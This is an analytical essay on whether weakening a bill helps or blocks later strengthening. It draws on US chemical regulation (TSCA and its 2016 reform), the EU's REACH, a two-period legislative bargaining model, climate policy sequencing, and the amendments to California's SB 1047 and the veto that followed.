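President Nixon's administration proposed federal controls on industrial chemicals in 1971. Both chambers of Congress passed bills in 1972 and again in 1973, but they couldn't agree on how much power the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should have over a chemical before it went on sale. The Senate wanted more advance screening than chemical companies did. The two chambers compromised in 1976, after a series of pollution scandals. The Toxic Substances Control Act passed the Senate 73 to 6 and the House 360 to 35.

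Under the act, companies had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but they didn't have to test it first. About 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market without required testing. To restrict one, EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", consider the economic consequences, and choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. To make a company test a chemical, EPA first needed evidence that it might be dangerous or that exposure was widespread, and often only testing could supply that evidence.

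Over the next three decades, EPA required testing for about 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and restricted only five chemicals or groups, according to Congress's auditors. Congress had ordered the limits on one of the five, the industrial coolants known as PCBs.

Another of the five was asbestos, which EPA chose as its test case. The agency began work in 1979 and banned most asbestos products in 1989. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save either 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule.

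Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, wrote that an agency seeking to ban a product bears a heavier burden than one seeking only to regulate it. EPA had compared an asbestos ban with no further regulation. The court said the agency should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and worked out the costs and benefits of each step toward a ban. It also objected that EPA had counted lives saved over only 13 years, then used lives saved after that period to justify high costs. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives, at $43 million to $76 million each.

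EPA never tried to ban another existing chemical under the 1976 terms. The surviving parts of its asbestos rule mainly stopped companies from introducing new uses, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*.

Most reformers concluded that the law had made a ban nearly impossible. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used internal EPA documents to argue that the agency could have won. Officials had ignored risks to the general population, assumed that protective equipment would keep workers safe, and refused to put a dollar value on the deaths they did count. She also found that the White House budget office had delayed the ban after lobbying by the asbestos industry. Her argument is plausible, because on EPA's own figures the whole ban would have cost between $2 million and $5.5 million per life saved, far less per life than the pipe ban alone.

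The 1976 compromise was still partly to blame. The court relied on the "least burdensome" clause, and Rothschild agrees that the act's trial-like procedures added to the delay. A better analysis might have saved the asbestos ban, but EPA would have needed one for each of thousands of chemicals.

### Lautenberg finds a Republican partner

Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the first of several reform bills in 2005. The later versions, called the Safe Chemicals Act, would have made companies show with "reasonable certainty" that a chemical caused no harm. States could have kept their own stricter rules. No Republican sponsored these bills. In July 2012 a Senate committee approved one on a party-line vote, and Lautenberg reintroduced it in April 2013, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Safe Chemicals Act of 2013*.

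Six weeks later, Lautenberg announced a different bill with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican. The two had drafted it with input from industry and environmentalists, according to Kamalick's *Major bipartisan bill to reform TSCA introduced in US Senate* (2013). The bill had 26 cosponsors, 13 from each party (ProPublica, *S.1009*). The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, and the Environmental Defense Fund both praised it (Winston & Strawn, *Senators Lautenberg and Vitter Introduce Bi-Partisan TSCA Reform Bill*, 2013).

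To get this support, Lautenberg dropped the demand that companies prove their chemicals safe and accepted a broad override of state law. He died less than two weeks after introducing the bill, and Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, took over the negotiations. A stronger version of the bill became law three years later.

| | Lautenberg–Vitter bill, May 2013 | Law, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | No "unreasonable risk", with no explicit ban on weighing costs | No "unreasonable risk", judged without regard to costs |
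| Deadlines | EPA largely sets its own timetable | At least 20 reviews under way within three and a half years, with time limits for finishing them and for writing rules |
| Fees | No new fees on industry | Up to about $25 million a year, for ten years |
| New state restrictions | Barred once EPA schedules a chemical for assessment or gives it low priority | Paused during many EPA reviews, and barred for uses that EPA regulates or finds safe |
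| Existing state restrictions | Overridden when EPA finishes its assessment | Kept if in place before April 22, 2016 |

The 2016 law also required EPA to decide whether a new chemical was safe before it could go on sale. This restored some of what the Senate had sought in the 1970s. EPA still had the burden of proof for existing chemicals.

### Who won back the lost ground

Lautenberg's compromise won over Republicans, but it met resistance mainly from Democrats in states with strict chemical rules. California's Barbara Boxer wouldn't accept its terms, and as chair of the Senate environment committee in 2013 and 2014, she could keep it from getting a vote.

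In 2014 Boxer offered a counterproposal that did not override state law and released a confidential draft of the deal. Vitter then withdrew from the talks. He and Udall introduced a new version in March 2015, after Republicans won the Senate and Boxer lost her chairmanship. It added fees and firmer deadlines, and it barred EPA from considering costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. It still stopped states from issuing new restrictions once EPA began studying a high-priority chemical. Boxer called it "worse than the existing statute", and attorneys general from eight states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, opposed it.

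Three other Democrats on the committee, Sheldon Whitehouse, Jeff Merkley and Cory Booker, then bargained for more state authority. They won changes that let states enforce rules matching the federal ones and protected state clean air and water laws. All three voted for the bill, which the committee approved 15 to 5 in April 2015. The bill's sponsors made these concessions in exchange for support from senators who wanted a stronger bill.

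Boxer voted no in committee but kept negotiating. By her account in the Senate, quoted by Rothschild, states would have up to a year and a half to act after EPA announced it was studying a chemical. If a company had requested the study, states could keep acting until EPA issued a final restriction. Boxer supported the final law. The House passed it 403 to 12 and the Senate passed it by voice vote, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The Foundation Is Set*.

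Industry put up with these changes because it disliked the status quo. Rothschild reports that states had passed more than 1,100 measures on chemical hazards by the 2010s. Companies often changed their products nationwide to meet the strictest one. After Maine restricted bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from all its products. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the states had widened the range of federal bills that industry would accept. Boxer and her allies could ask for more because companies faced several years of new state laws if talks failed.

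### A trade, made after the first offer

In 2013, Lautenberg made concessions in negotiations with Vitter, and in return Vitter sponsored the bill and other Republicans joined him. Before he compromised, Lautenberg had shown that he could get a strict bill through committee. Republicans complained about that vote because he had already agreed to bipartisan talks, but they kept negotiating with him.

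The concession was still risky because a cosponsor can withdraw, as Vitter did for a time in 2014. The senators' agreement also didn't bind House Republicans, who wrote their own, narrower bill in 2015.

The sequence is encouraging for a sponsor who worries that one concession will lead to another. Lautenberg's compromise became the starting point for bargaining, and the bill then got stronger. It helped that the deal needed more Democratic votes, which gave legislators who wanted a stricter bill something to offer. It also helped that industry badly wanted the override, which those legislators could cut back a piece at a time. A sponsor who had conceded the override without getting anything in return would have had less to bargain with.

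Some environmental groups never accepted the concessions. WHYY's *New chemical safety bill from Lautenberg, Vitter may finally strengthen regulations* quotes Andy Igrejas, who ran the coalition Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families, calling the 2013 bill "definitely a compromise". By March 2015 he was calling the new version "weak tea in a chipped cup".

Rothschild argues instead that Democrats asked for the wrong thing in return. They prioritized removing costs from the decision about risk because they believed cost-benefit analysis had doomed the asbestos ban. But EPA can also underestimate a risk by leaving out some of the people exposed or assuming that workers always wear gloves. She writes that the first Trump administration did this with several chemicals. If EPA finds that a use is safe, states can't impose new restrictions on that use, so a bad federal assessment now does more damage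 than it did before 2016.

She would have preferred to make industry prove that a chemical's benefits outweighed its harms, but Lautenberg's bills had included a similar requirement and failed to attract Republicans. Her more modest suggestion, a rule against unduly narrow assessments, might have been achievable, but nobody seems to have tested whether Republicans would have accepted it in exchange for the override.

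### What EPA has done with its new powers

In 2024, EPA issued final restrictions on asbestos and four widely used solvents, as many chemicals as it had restricted in the first three decades of the old law. EPA acted faster partly because the 2016 law required it to review chemicals on a schedule. The choice of president also mattered, since the Biden administration wrote these rules.

But in September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the rule on one of the solvents, methylene chloride, along with EPA's finding that it posed an unreasonable risk. The judges called EPA's analysis arbitrary and said it lacked substantial evidence, according to Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*. Congress had removed the "least burdensome" clause in 2016 but kept the 1976 requirement for substantial evidence, which is stricter than the test courts apply to most federal rules. This supports Rothschild's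 view that reformers misjudged what was wrong with the law.

Two months later the same court left the new asbestos ban standing. It is the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal (Gelman 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). But in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) dismissed the case without deciding whether EPA had justified the ban. He did so because none of the challengers had properly shown that the ban harmed them. They included unions and health groups that wanted a stricter rule, as well as industry groups, whose opening brief had almost nothing on the point. Better-prepared opponents could still persuade the court to throw out another rule.

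### How Europe softened REACH

The European Union tried to put the burden of proof on companies, which Lautenberg had been unable to do. In a February 2001 white paper, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed that companies supply safety data on every chemical they made or imported in quantities of at least one tonne a year. Companies would have to register about 30,000 substances and get permission to use the most dangerous ones. The plan became REACH, short for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals.

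In May 2003 the Commission published a draft for comment and received more than 6,000 responses. Chemical companies warned of job losses. That September the leaders of Germany, France and Britain wrote to the Commission's president that the plan threatened European industry. The United States also lobbied against it. According to a 2004 report for Representative Henry Waxman, American officials gathered objections from chemical companies and passed them on to European governments.

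The Commission's formal proposal, in October 2003, was much weaker. It exempted polymers, the main ingredients of plastics, from registration and no longer required full safety reports for chemicals made in quantities under ten tonnes a year. The Commission estimated that its changes had cut the direct cost to industry from €12.6 billion to €2.3 billion.

These were preemptive concessions. Industry and three powerful governments had asked for them but had not promised to support the result. Industry kept lobbying, and the European Parliament and the member states' ministers further reduced the testing requirements for many of the chemicals made in small amounts, which made up most of the 30,000. Parliament also wanted companies to replace the most dangerous substances whenever a safer alternative existed. The final deal let companies keep using some of these substances if they controlled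 the risks adequately, but required them to submit a replacement plan if a suitable alternative existed. Parliament approved the law in December 2006 by 529 votes to 98.

It is hard to say whether the early cuts were necessary. The three governments had large blocs of votes among the ministers, so the ministers might well have rejected the 2001 plan. But those governments had already stated their objections, and the Commission could have offered the cuts during negotiations with them. By making the cuts first, it gave ministers and Parliament a lower starting point.

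However, the law kept its central requirement that companies register a chemical before selling it in Europe. By the last major deadline, in 2018, companies had registered about 21,500 substances. The registrations provided far more safety information than EPA ever obtained by ordering tests, though much of it is incomplete. German government scientists reported the same year that about a third of the files they had checked on high-volume chemicals fell short of the rules.

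Banning a chemical is still slow, because regulators have to assess the risks for each restriction themselves. EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counts 11 restrictions adopted since 2022, with six more in the final stages. One restriction can cover many substances, so that figure understates how many substances REACH restricts.

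### Reopening the American bargain

Ten years after the 2016 law, industry is asking Congress to change it, mainly complaining that EPA takes too long to approve new chemicals. In January 2026 House Republicans released a draft that would speed up approvals and narrow the health and environmental concerns EPA could raise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). A Senate draft released the next month dealt mostly with new chemicals and would extend EPA's fees for 20 years.

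The 2016 coalition has split over these drafts. The American Chemistry Council called them a "once-in-a-decade chance", while the Environmental Defense Fund said the House draft would gut the law (*Draft House Bill Would Gut Toxic Substances Control Act*, 2026). Borst (2026) reported in *Hearing shows partisan divide over TSCA reforms* that House Democrats overwhelmingly opposed their chamber's draft.

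The ten-year limit on fees gave opponents of the current rules a chance to change them. EPA's authority to charge companies was due to lapse at the end of September 2026, so Congress had to revisit at least that part of the law. With elections approaching, it put off larger changes and extended the fees only until December 11, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. Democrats then won both chambers. The extension was still in effect as of December 5. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the departing Congress may still renew the fees but probably won't change much else.

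The text of the 2016 compromise hasn't changed, but EPA has applied it differently under each administration. The agency is now rewriting its procedure for evaluating existing chemicals for the third time since 2016 (Latham & Watkins, *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, 2026). If EPA decides to count fewer kinds of exposure, industry can benefit without a new law. A narrow evaluation could also trigger the federal override of state rules, which Democrats accepted in 2016.

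### Why European industry wants REACH left closed

In Europe, the first push to reopen the law came from the Commission, which announced in 2020 that it would revise REACH as part of a plan to reduce pollution. It postponed the proposal several times, and as its priorities moved toward helping industry compete, the revision became more about simplifying the rules. An internal review board rejected a version in September 2025, and on April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told the European Parliament that the Commission would drop the full revision, National Law Review reported.

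Chemical companies welcomed the decision. The German industry association, VCI, praised it while noting that the EU already had some of the world's strictest chemical rules, according to C&I's *EU REACH regulation*. Companies that had spent years fighting REACH now preferred it to an uncertain rewrite. That is a kind of success for the 2006 compromise, but it also means the law will stay roughly as negotiated, although its supporters had hoped to strengthen it. Campaigners blame lobbying. Food Packaging Forum cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a watchdog group, of 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society.

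REACH may still get weaker. The Commission plans to "simplify and modernise" it through committees of national officials, which leaves out the European Parliament, according to *REACH revision abandoned* (2026) by pinfa, a group that represents makers of flame retardants. EU ministers have already loosened some related rules. On November 19, they approved simpler requirements for chemical labels and cosmetics and delayed new labeling rules from 2028 to 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026).

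## Does a weak first law lead to a stronger one or block it?

Congress took forty years to strengthen the weak chemicals law of 1976, but only twelve to extend its first airline smoking ban from short flights to every flight to or from the United States. If a sponsor can only get a weak law today, how soon Congress strengthens it will depend on who holds power when the law next comes up, and on how the law affects its supporters and opponents in the meantime.

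### Today's law is tomorrow's status quo

In the setter model, a pivotal actor either accepts a sponsor's offer or keeps existing law. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, add a second round, in which whatever passed in the first is the status quo. An election may come between the rounds, so nobody knows during the first who will write the next bill or whose agreement it will need.

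The person who writes the next bill and the pivotal actor are "aligned" if some change to the law would please both. For a sponsor who wants stricter rules, the alignment is friendly if she writes the bill and the pivotal actor also wants a stricter law. It is hostile if an opponent writes the bill and the pivotal actor wants a weaker law. If the two are misaligned, the law stays as it is.

On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, suppose again that existing law is at 10 and that the current governor prefers 40 but will sign anything up to 70. The sponsor wants 100. She can pass nothing, a weak law at 30, or the strongest law he will sign, at 70. In the friendly future, she proposes the next bill to a governor who prefers 60. In the hostile future, an opponent who wants 0 proposes it to a governor who prefers 20.

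| Law passed today | Where it ends in the friendly future | Where it ends in the hostile future |
|---|---|---|
| None (status quo of 10) | 100 | 10 |
| Weak law (30) | 90 | 10 |
| Strongest passable law (70) | 70 | 0 |

A governor whose ideal is 60 dislikes a status quo of 10 enough to accept even the sponsor's ideal. If the law is already at 30, he will accept nothing above 90, and if it is at 70, he finds it too strict. In the hostile future, the governor whose ideal is 20 would rather have no rule than keep a law at 70. The law therefore ends up weaker than it would have been if the sponsor had never passed the strong version.

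Suppose every point is worth the same to her. If she is sure the friendly future is coming, passing the law at 70 gains her 60 points now and loses her 30 later. Waiting is better only if the later period counts more than twice as much as the present. That is plausible, since the first period might last two years and the second twenty. If the two futures are equally likely, the later outcome averages 55 without a law and 35 with the strong law. Waiting would then give up 60 points now to gain 20 later, so the later period would have to count more than three times as much as the present.

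The weak law is never the single best choice if the friendly future is certain. With equal odds, it is best when the later period counts about 2.7 to 4 times as much as the present. It gives some protection now and lowers the later average by only five points.

These thresholds depend on how much the sponsor dislikes very bad outcomes. Buisseret and Bernhardt measure losses by the square of distance, as Bos does. In this example, that measure raises the two thresholds for waiting to 8 and about 5. With equal odds, the weak law is then best whenever the later period counts between about 3 and 64 times as much as the present, so a cautious sponsor has much more reason to take it.

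If she expects gridlock, she should pass as much as she can now. Suppose she will still be writing bills, but the next governor's preferred level will be 20. A law passed now at 70 would stay there, but if the level were still 10 when that governor took office, she could raise it only to 30.

In the model, it is also better to hold back just before an election, when the next chance to change the law is close, and to act boldly just after one. From 1974 to 2013, members of Congress introduced 35 percent of their bills in the first four months of each two-year session and almost 70 percent in the first year. That fits the prediction, but legislators would start early anyway because bills take a long time to pass.

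### Why an opponent might offer reform

An opponent who wants no rule at all can face the same choice in reverse. Suppose he writes the bills today but expects the friendly future, in which reformers take over. If he does nothing, the law will go from 10 to 100. If he passes a law at 30 now, it will go to 90. If he passes one at 60, it will stay there, because 60 is exactly what the next governor wants. Compared with doing nothing, passing the law at 60 makes it 50 points stricter now but 40 points weaker later, which is worthwhile for him if the later period counts more than 1.25 times as much as the present.

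Buisseret and Bernhardt show that an opponent of reform may propose more reform than a reformer would. This happens when reformers will probably control both the next bill and the decision on it, and both sides care enough about the future. The reformer holds back to keep the next pivotal actor dissatisfied, while the opponent makes concessions to satisfy that actor.

People who think a weak first law blocks a stronger one can point to examples in British history. A Conservative government gave many working-class men the vote in 1867, and the historian G. D. H. Cole argued that this postponed further reform for nearly twenty years. In 1958 the Conservatives let people without inherited titles join the House of Lords for life. The Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, objected that this made the chamber look respectable without changing its powers. Forty years later, the Conservative politician Andrew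 Tyrie agreed that his party's reforms had protected the Lords from people who wanted to abolish it.

In 1969 the Labour politician Michael Foot helped defeat his own government's bill to restrict the votes of hereditary members of the House of Lords. He wanted to abolish the Lords and feared that reform would help it survive. But the Lords still exists, and its hereditary members kept their votes for another thirty years.

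Some American environmentalists made a similar bet on the 2009 climate bill. TheClean.org, a coalition of grassroots groups, opposed it partly because the public might see a signing ceremony and think the problem was solved. The bill died in the Senate for other reasons, and Congress has never passed a comparable limit on emissions. Its next major climate law, in 2022, relied mostly on subsidies, and in 2025 Congress voted to end many of them early. These cases show that favorable political conditions can take a long time to arrive, but they can't show how often holding out succeeds, because Buisseret and Bernhardt chose their examples to illustrate the model.

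A sponsor may be able to use the prospect of a reformer victory to get a stricter law now. The main version of the model assumes that today's governor cares only about the present. If he instead looks ahead and expects reformers to win, he knows that refusing a bill now will lead to a law at 100 later, which is 60 points stricter than he wants. If he gives both periods equal weight, he will sign a law as strict as 85 today because it will stay there. American chemical companies made a similar calculation before 2016, when they expected more state rules.

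### How a first law can build support for the next

The model assumes that a law doesn't affect who will hold power later or what they will want, but a law can change both. Buisseret and Bernhardt mention Margaret Thatcher's policy of letting tenants buy their government-owned homes, which may have changed the new owners' views on redistribution.

A weak safety law can win support for a stronger one. If the weak law creates an agency, the agency's staff can document problems and draft the next set of rules. If it requires companies to report accidents or test results, legislators have better evidence the next time they debate the subject. Companies that have already paid to comply may also want the law to bind their rivals, as some oil and gas companies did with methane limits.

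The same thing happened with CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. The United States banned them from most aerosol sprays in 1978, while many other countries did not. In 1986 the main American industry group endorsed international limits, partly because it feared that Congress or regulators would otherwise impose more rules on American companies alone.

Climate researchers call this approach policy sequencing. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of it with examples from Germany and California. Policymakers identify the obstacles to a strict policy, then start with measures that remove them. Subsidies for solar power, for instance, make clean energy cheaper and create companies that will lobby for more of it. PIK's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy* describes a plan for Germany to close some coal plants by regulation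 first and raise the carbon price in the following decade.

*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) has the best cross-country data. It sorts climate policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations and carbon pricing, and records when countries first used each type in each of six sectors. In 12 of the 15 countries that had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020, pricing tended to come after all the other types.

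When countries adopted a carbon price, they had already used an average of 29.5 of the 48 possible combinations of policy and sector. That was about 11 more than the average for countries that had not adopted one by the same year. Adopters that had used more combinations also tended to start with a higher price, although this result depended more heavily on a few countries. The starting price matters because governments tend to leave carbon prices unchanged.

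This pattern doesn't prove that the earlier policies made carbon pricing possible. Governments planning to price carbon may have deliberately introduced easier measures first. Part of the link also seems to reflect other differences between countries, since it weakened when Linsenmeier and colleagues accounted for characteristics such as income and fossil fuel reserves. They also left out Finland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Poland because of incomplete policy data. These countries were among the first to price carbon, so they could well be exceptions to the pattern.

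Earlier policies are not enough on their own to produce a national carbon price, either. By the end of 2020, some of the world's largest emitters had adopted similar sets of policies but no national price. China opened a national permit market in 2021, but the United States still has no national carbon price.

Most of these countries added a new kind of policy, whereas a sponsor who softens a bill usually hopes to strengthen the same law later. *Starting low, reaching high?*, by Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, is closer to the sponsor's situation because it studies how individual EU climate laws became stricter. One was the EU's market in emission permits, which opened in 2005 with caps set largely by national governments. They gave away so many permits that the price fell almost to zero in 2007. In 2013 a single EU cap replaced the national ones, and it then shrank each year by 1.74 percent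 of a fixed baseline. A 2023 revision raised that rate to 4.3 percent.

According to Leipprand and colleagues, several choices may have made the EU's laws easier to strengthen, including tools for controlling costs, ways to compensate reluctant governments or companies, and the option of moving decisions from national governments to the EU. A sponsor who has to weaken part of her bill should therefore be reluctant to give up the agency or the reporting duty. She can raise a low standard later, but it will be harder to prove that it needs raising if nobody has collected the evidence.

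### How a first law can use up support

Partial progress can make people less interested in going further. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) found in experiments with voters, activists and government officials that modest voluntary environmental programs by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. A weak law might have a similar effect because it usually covers a whole industry, though it isn't voluntary.

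Other experiments have tested whether mild measures reduce support for a carbon tax. In one, 70 percent of people supported the tax when it was the only option, but only 55 percent did when they could also choose to sign households up for green electricity by default. Support fell by a similar amount among alumni of a public policy school. In a later experiment, telling people how little the default would reduce total emissions eliminated the drop. The sponsor of a weak law could try the same thing by saying, when it passes, how much of the problem it leaves unsolved.

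Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, found no such drop. They had 303 people in Iran and more than 900 in Australia rate how effective climate measures were before answering questions about policy. Some people saw mostly or only lifestyle changes, and others saw mostly or only government policies. Support for government policies was about the same whichever list people saw. These participants rated the measures, whereas people in the carbon tax experiment chose which ones to adopt. Perhaps people lose interest in a strict policy mainly when they can pick an easier one instead.

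Donors may also lose interest after a partial win. Gupta (2010), in *The Power of Incremental Outcomes*, found that donations and program spending in the American movement against the death penalty rose after small gains, then fell. A sponsor might therefore have a better chance of strengthening a law soon after it passes than several years later. Campaigns for safety rules may not follow the same pattern, however.

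The kind of organization behind a law may also matter. *The pitfalls of winning* (Faupel, 2010) compared two early feminist organizations and found that single-issue groups react more sharply to changes around them, so they may find it harder to keep supporters active over the long term. A group that campaigns on several issues has other reasons to keep operating after its bill passes.

Small wins don't always end a movement. Bridgespan (2024), a consultancy for nonprofits, looked at ten major American policy changes and counted an average of at least 40 smaller wins over the 25 to 30 years before each one. But it chose only campaigns that eventually succeeded, so its count excludes movements that won something small and then faded.

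Passing a weak law can also use up favors that a sponsor could have traded for a stronger law later. In the friendly future, a law at 30 lets her reach 90. She could reach 100 if she could also offer the next governor a favor worth ten points to him, but not if she has already used that favor to pass the weak law.

Industry's wish for a single national standard is often safety advocates' best leverage. In 2016, Democrats could still offer to override state rules in exchange for a stronger chemicals law. Health groups couldn't make that offer to get a stronger cigarette warning, because cigarette companies had had an override since 1965. An override also stops states from trying stricter rules, which removes both the evidence that those rules work and the pressure on companies to seek a federal law.

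### Clauses that keep a weak law open

A sponsor who has to accept a weak law can still bargain over how hard it will be to strengthen. For example, the law could require officials to review the rules after a fixed period, or let an agency set the standards so that it can tighten them without a new law.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, began with modest limits that countries later tightened. It required them to cut their use of the main CFCs only by half, but also to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. If they couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' total consumption could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change would bind every member. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries up to 1996. New evidence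 of ozone damage and better substitutes made these steps much easier, but governments also had a meeting already scheduled where they could agree to them.

Review dates are weaker when nobody can enforce the result. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries are supposed to submit new pledges every five years, but each one decides what to promise. Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for their latest pledges.

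American air pollution law gives citizens more power by letting them enforce review deadlines in court. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years, but the agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and left it unchanged for thirty years. Environmentalists sued, and a court ordered the agency to complete its overdue review, which led it to cut the limit by 90 percent in 2008.

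Delegation also has a drawback, because an agency that can tighten a rule can usually loosen it. Delegating gives more of the decision to whoever runs the agency. The FDA's changing plans for menthol and the EPA's repeated rewriting of its chemical reviews show how much an agency's decisions can vary between presidents. A sponsor can limit this risk by writing a minimum standard into the law and letting the agency set only stricter ones.

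An expiry date forces legislators to vote again, but it can easily help the wrong side. Suppose the law at 70 expires before the second round and the status quo returns to 10.

| Who writes the next bill | Next governor | Permanent law ends at | Expiring law ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| Opponent | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Sponsor | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Opponent | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The expiring law does better in the friendly and hostile futures because the sponsor gets protection now without changing where the next round starts. It does much worse in the last two rows because an opponent who controls which bills come up can let it expire by doing nothing.

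This is roughly what happened to the federal ban on assault weapons. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit that helped win votes. In 2004 President Bush said he would sign an extension, and 52 senators voted to attach one to another bill, which then failed. House leaders never brought an extension to a vote, and the ban lapsed that September.

It is usually safer to give the concession an expiry date, as Congress did in 1965 with its ban on stricter cigarette advertising rules. A later law gave the companies a permanent override of state rules but also banned cigarette commercials on television and radio.

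## What did softening do for the California and New York AI safety bills?

California's legislature has passed two bills on the most powerful AI models. Senator Scott Wiener weakened the first, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. In 2025 Wiener tried again with a much milder bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that borrow from it.

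### What SB 1047 gave up

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Developers had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar disasters. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024. In June an Assembly committee made it stricter by requiring outside audits from 2028 and removing an exemption from some of the bill's duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called the requirements "not onerous".

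The AI company Anthropic disagreed. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) argued that much of the opposition was to provisions that did little to prevent a catastrophe. It wanted the bill to make companies publish safety plans and be honest about them, but let them decide what the plans contained. A company would share liability for a disaster if a poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic promised to support the bill if Wiener made all of its proposed changes, but it might not if he made only some of them.

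Wiener made some of them.

| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | No division, but an existing agency got several of its powers |
| Remove references to perjury | No perjury penalties |
| Sharply limit enforcement before any harm | Civil penalties only for harm or imminent risk, though the attorney general could still seek court orders |
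| Drop a rule on uniform prices | No pricing rule |
| Exempt people who spend under $10 million adapting a model | Exemption added |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Checks kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Still 72 hours |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Lighter duties for contractors |

Others besides Anthropic also asked for changes. Calvin attributes the removal of the pricing rule to startups and larger companies, and the $10 million exemption was meant to protect open-source developers, who release models for others to adapt. The August amendments also tightened the bill in a few places. Companies had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face penalties.

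### Who changed position in 2024

Anthropic moved partway toward supporting Wiener's bill after he made some of the changes it had asked for. In a second letter, dated August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, but it wasn't certain.

Most other opponents didn't change their position. OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill the same day Anthropic wrote to Newsom. The next day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged a veto. Google and Meta also remained opposed, and ThePrint carried a Reuters report that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the amendments as "window dressing", according to SC Media.

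Wiener's concessions had so little effect because abolishing an agency or removing perjury penalties couldn't satisfy people who objected to any state law of this kind. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had already criticized the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 7, and she and seven colleagues wrote to Newsom about it on August 15. After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised Wiener's "great improvements", especially the public reporting, but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill. They thought the science of testing AI models was too immature to support such a law and that the state should defer to Congress. OpenAI also preferred federal regulation.

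The votes didn't improve either. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported an Assembly vote of 41 to 9 on August 28. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, later gave the totals as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. (Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call, which probably explains the difference.) Nine senators voted against the weaker bill, compared with one against the stronger version. Opponents had lobbied hard between the two Senate votes, so the amendments may have prevented greater losses.

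The amendments may also have helped the bill get through the Appropriations Committee. Anthropic had addressed its July letter to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, and the committee passed the bill with the amendments. If Wicks insisted on them, Wiener traded them for passage through her committee, even though he got nothing from most of the companies.

Anthropic drew a different lesson, telling Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process." This is a reasonable argument for conceding early, before opponents have organized and taken public positions. But OpenAI wanted federal rules, so it might have opposed even a leaner state bill in February.

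### The veto

While Wiener was amending the bill, Newsom promised nothing. His spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times only that the governor would evaluate the bill on its merits.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do. But he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that a state law might be warranted.

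The August amendments did little to address these objections. Newsom mainly objected to the cost threshold, which Wiener had defended as a way to spare startups. Lowering it would have addressed Newsom's complaint but given more companies a reason to oppose the bill. In a press release from his office, Wiener replied that Newsom had criticized the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough.

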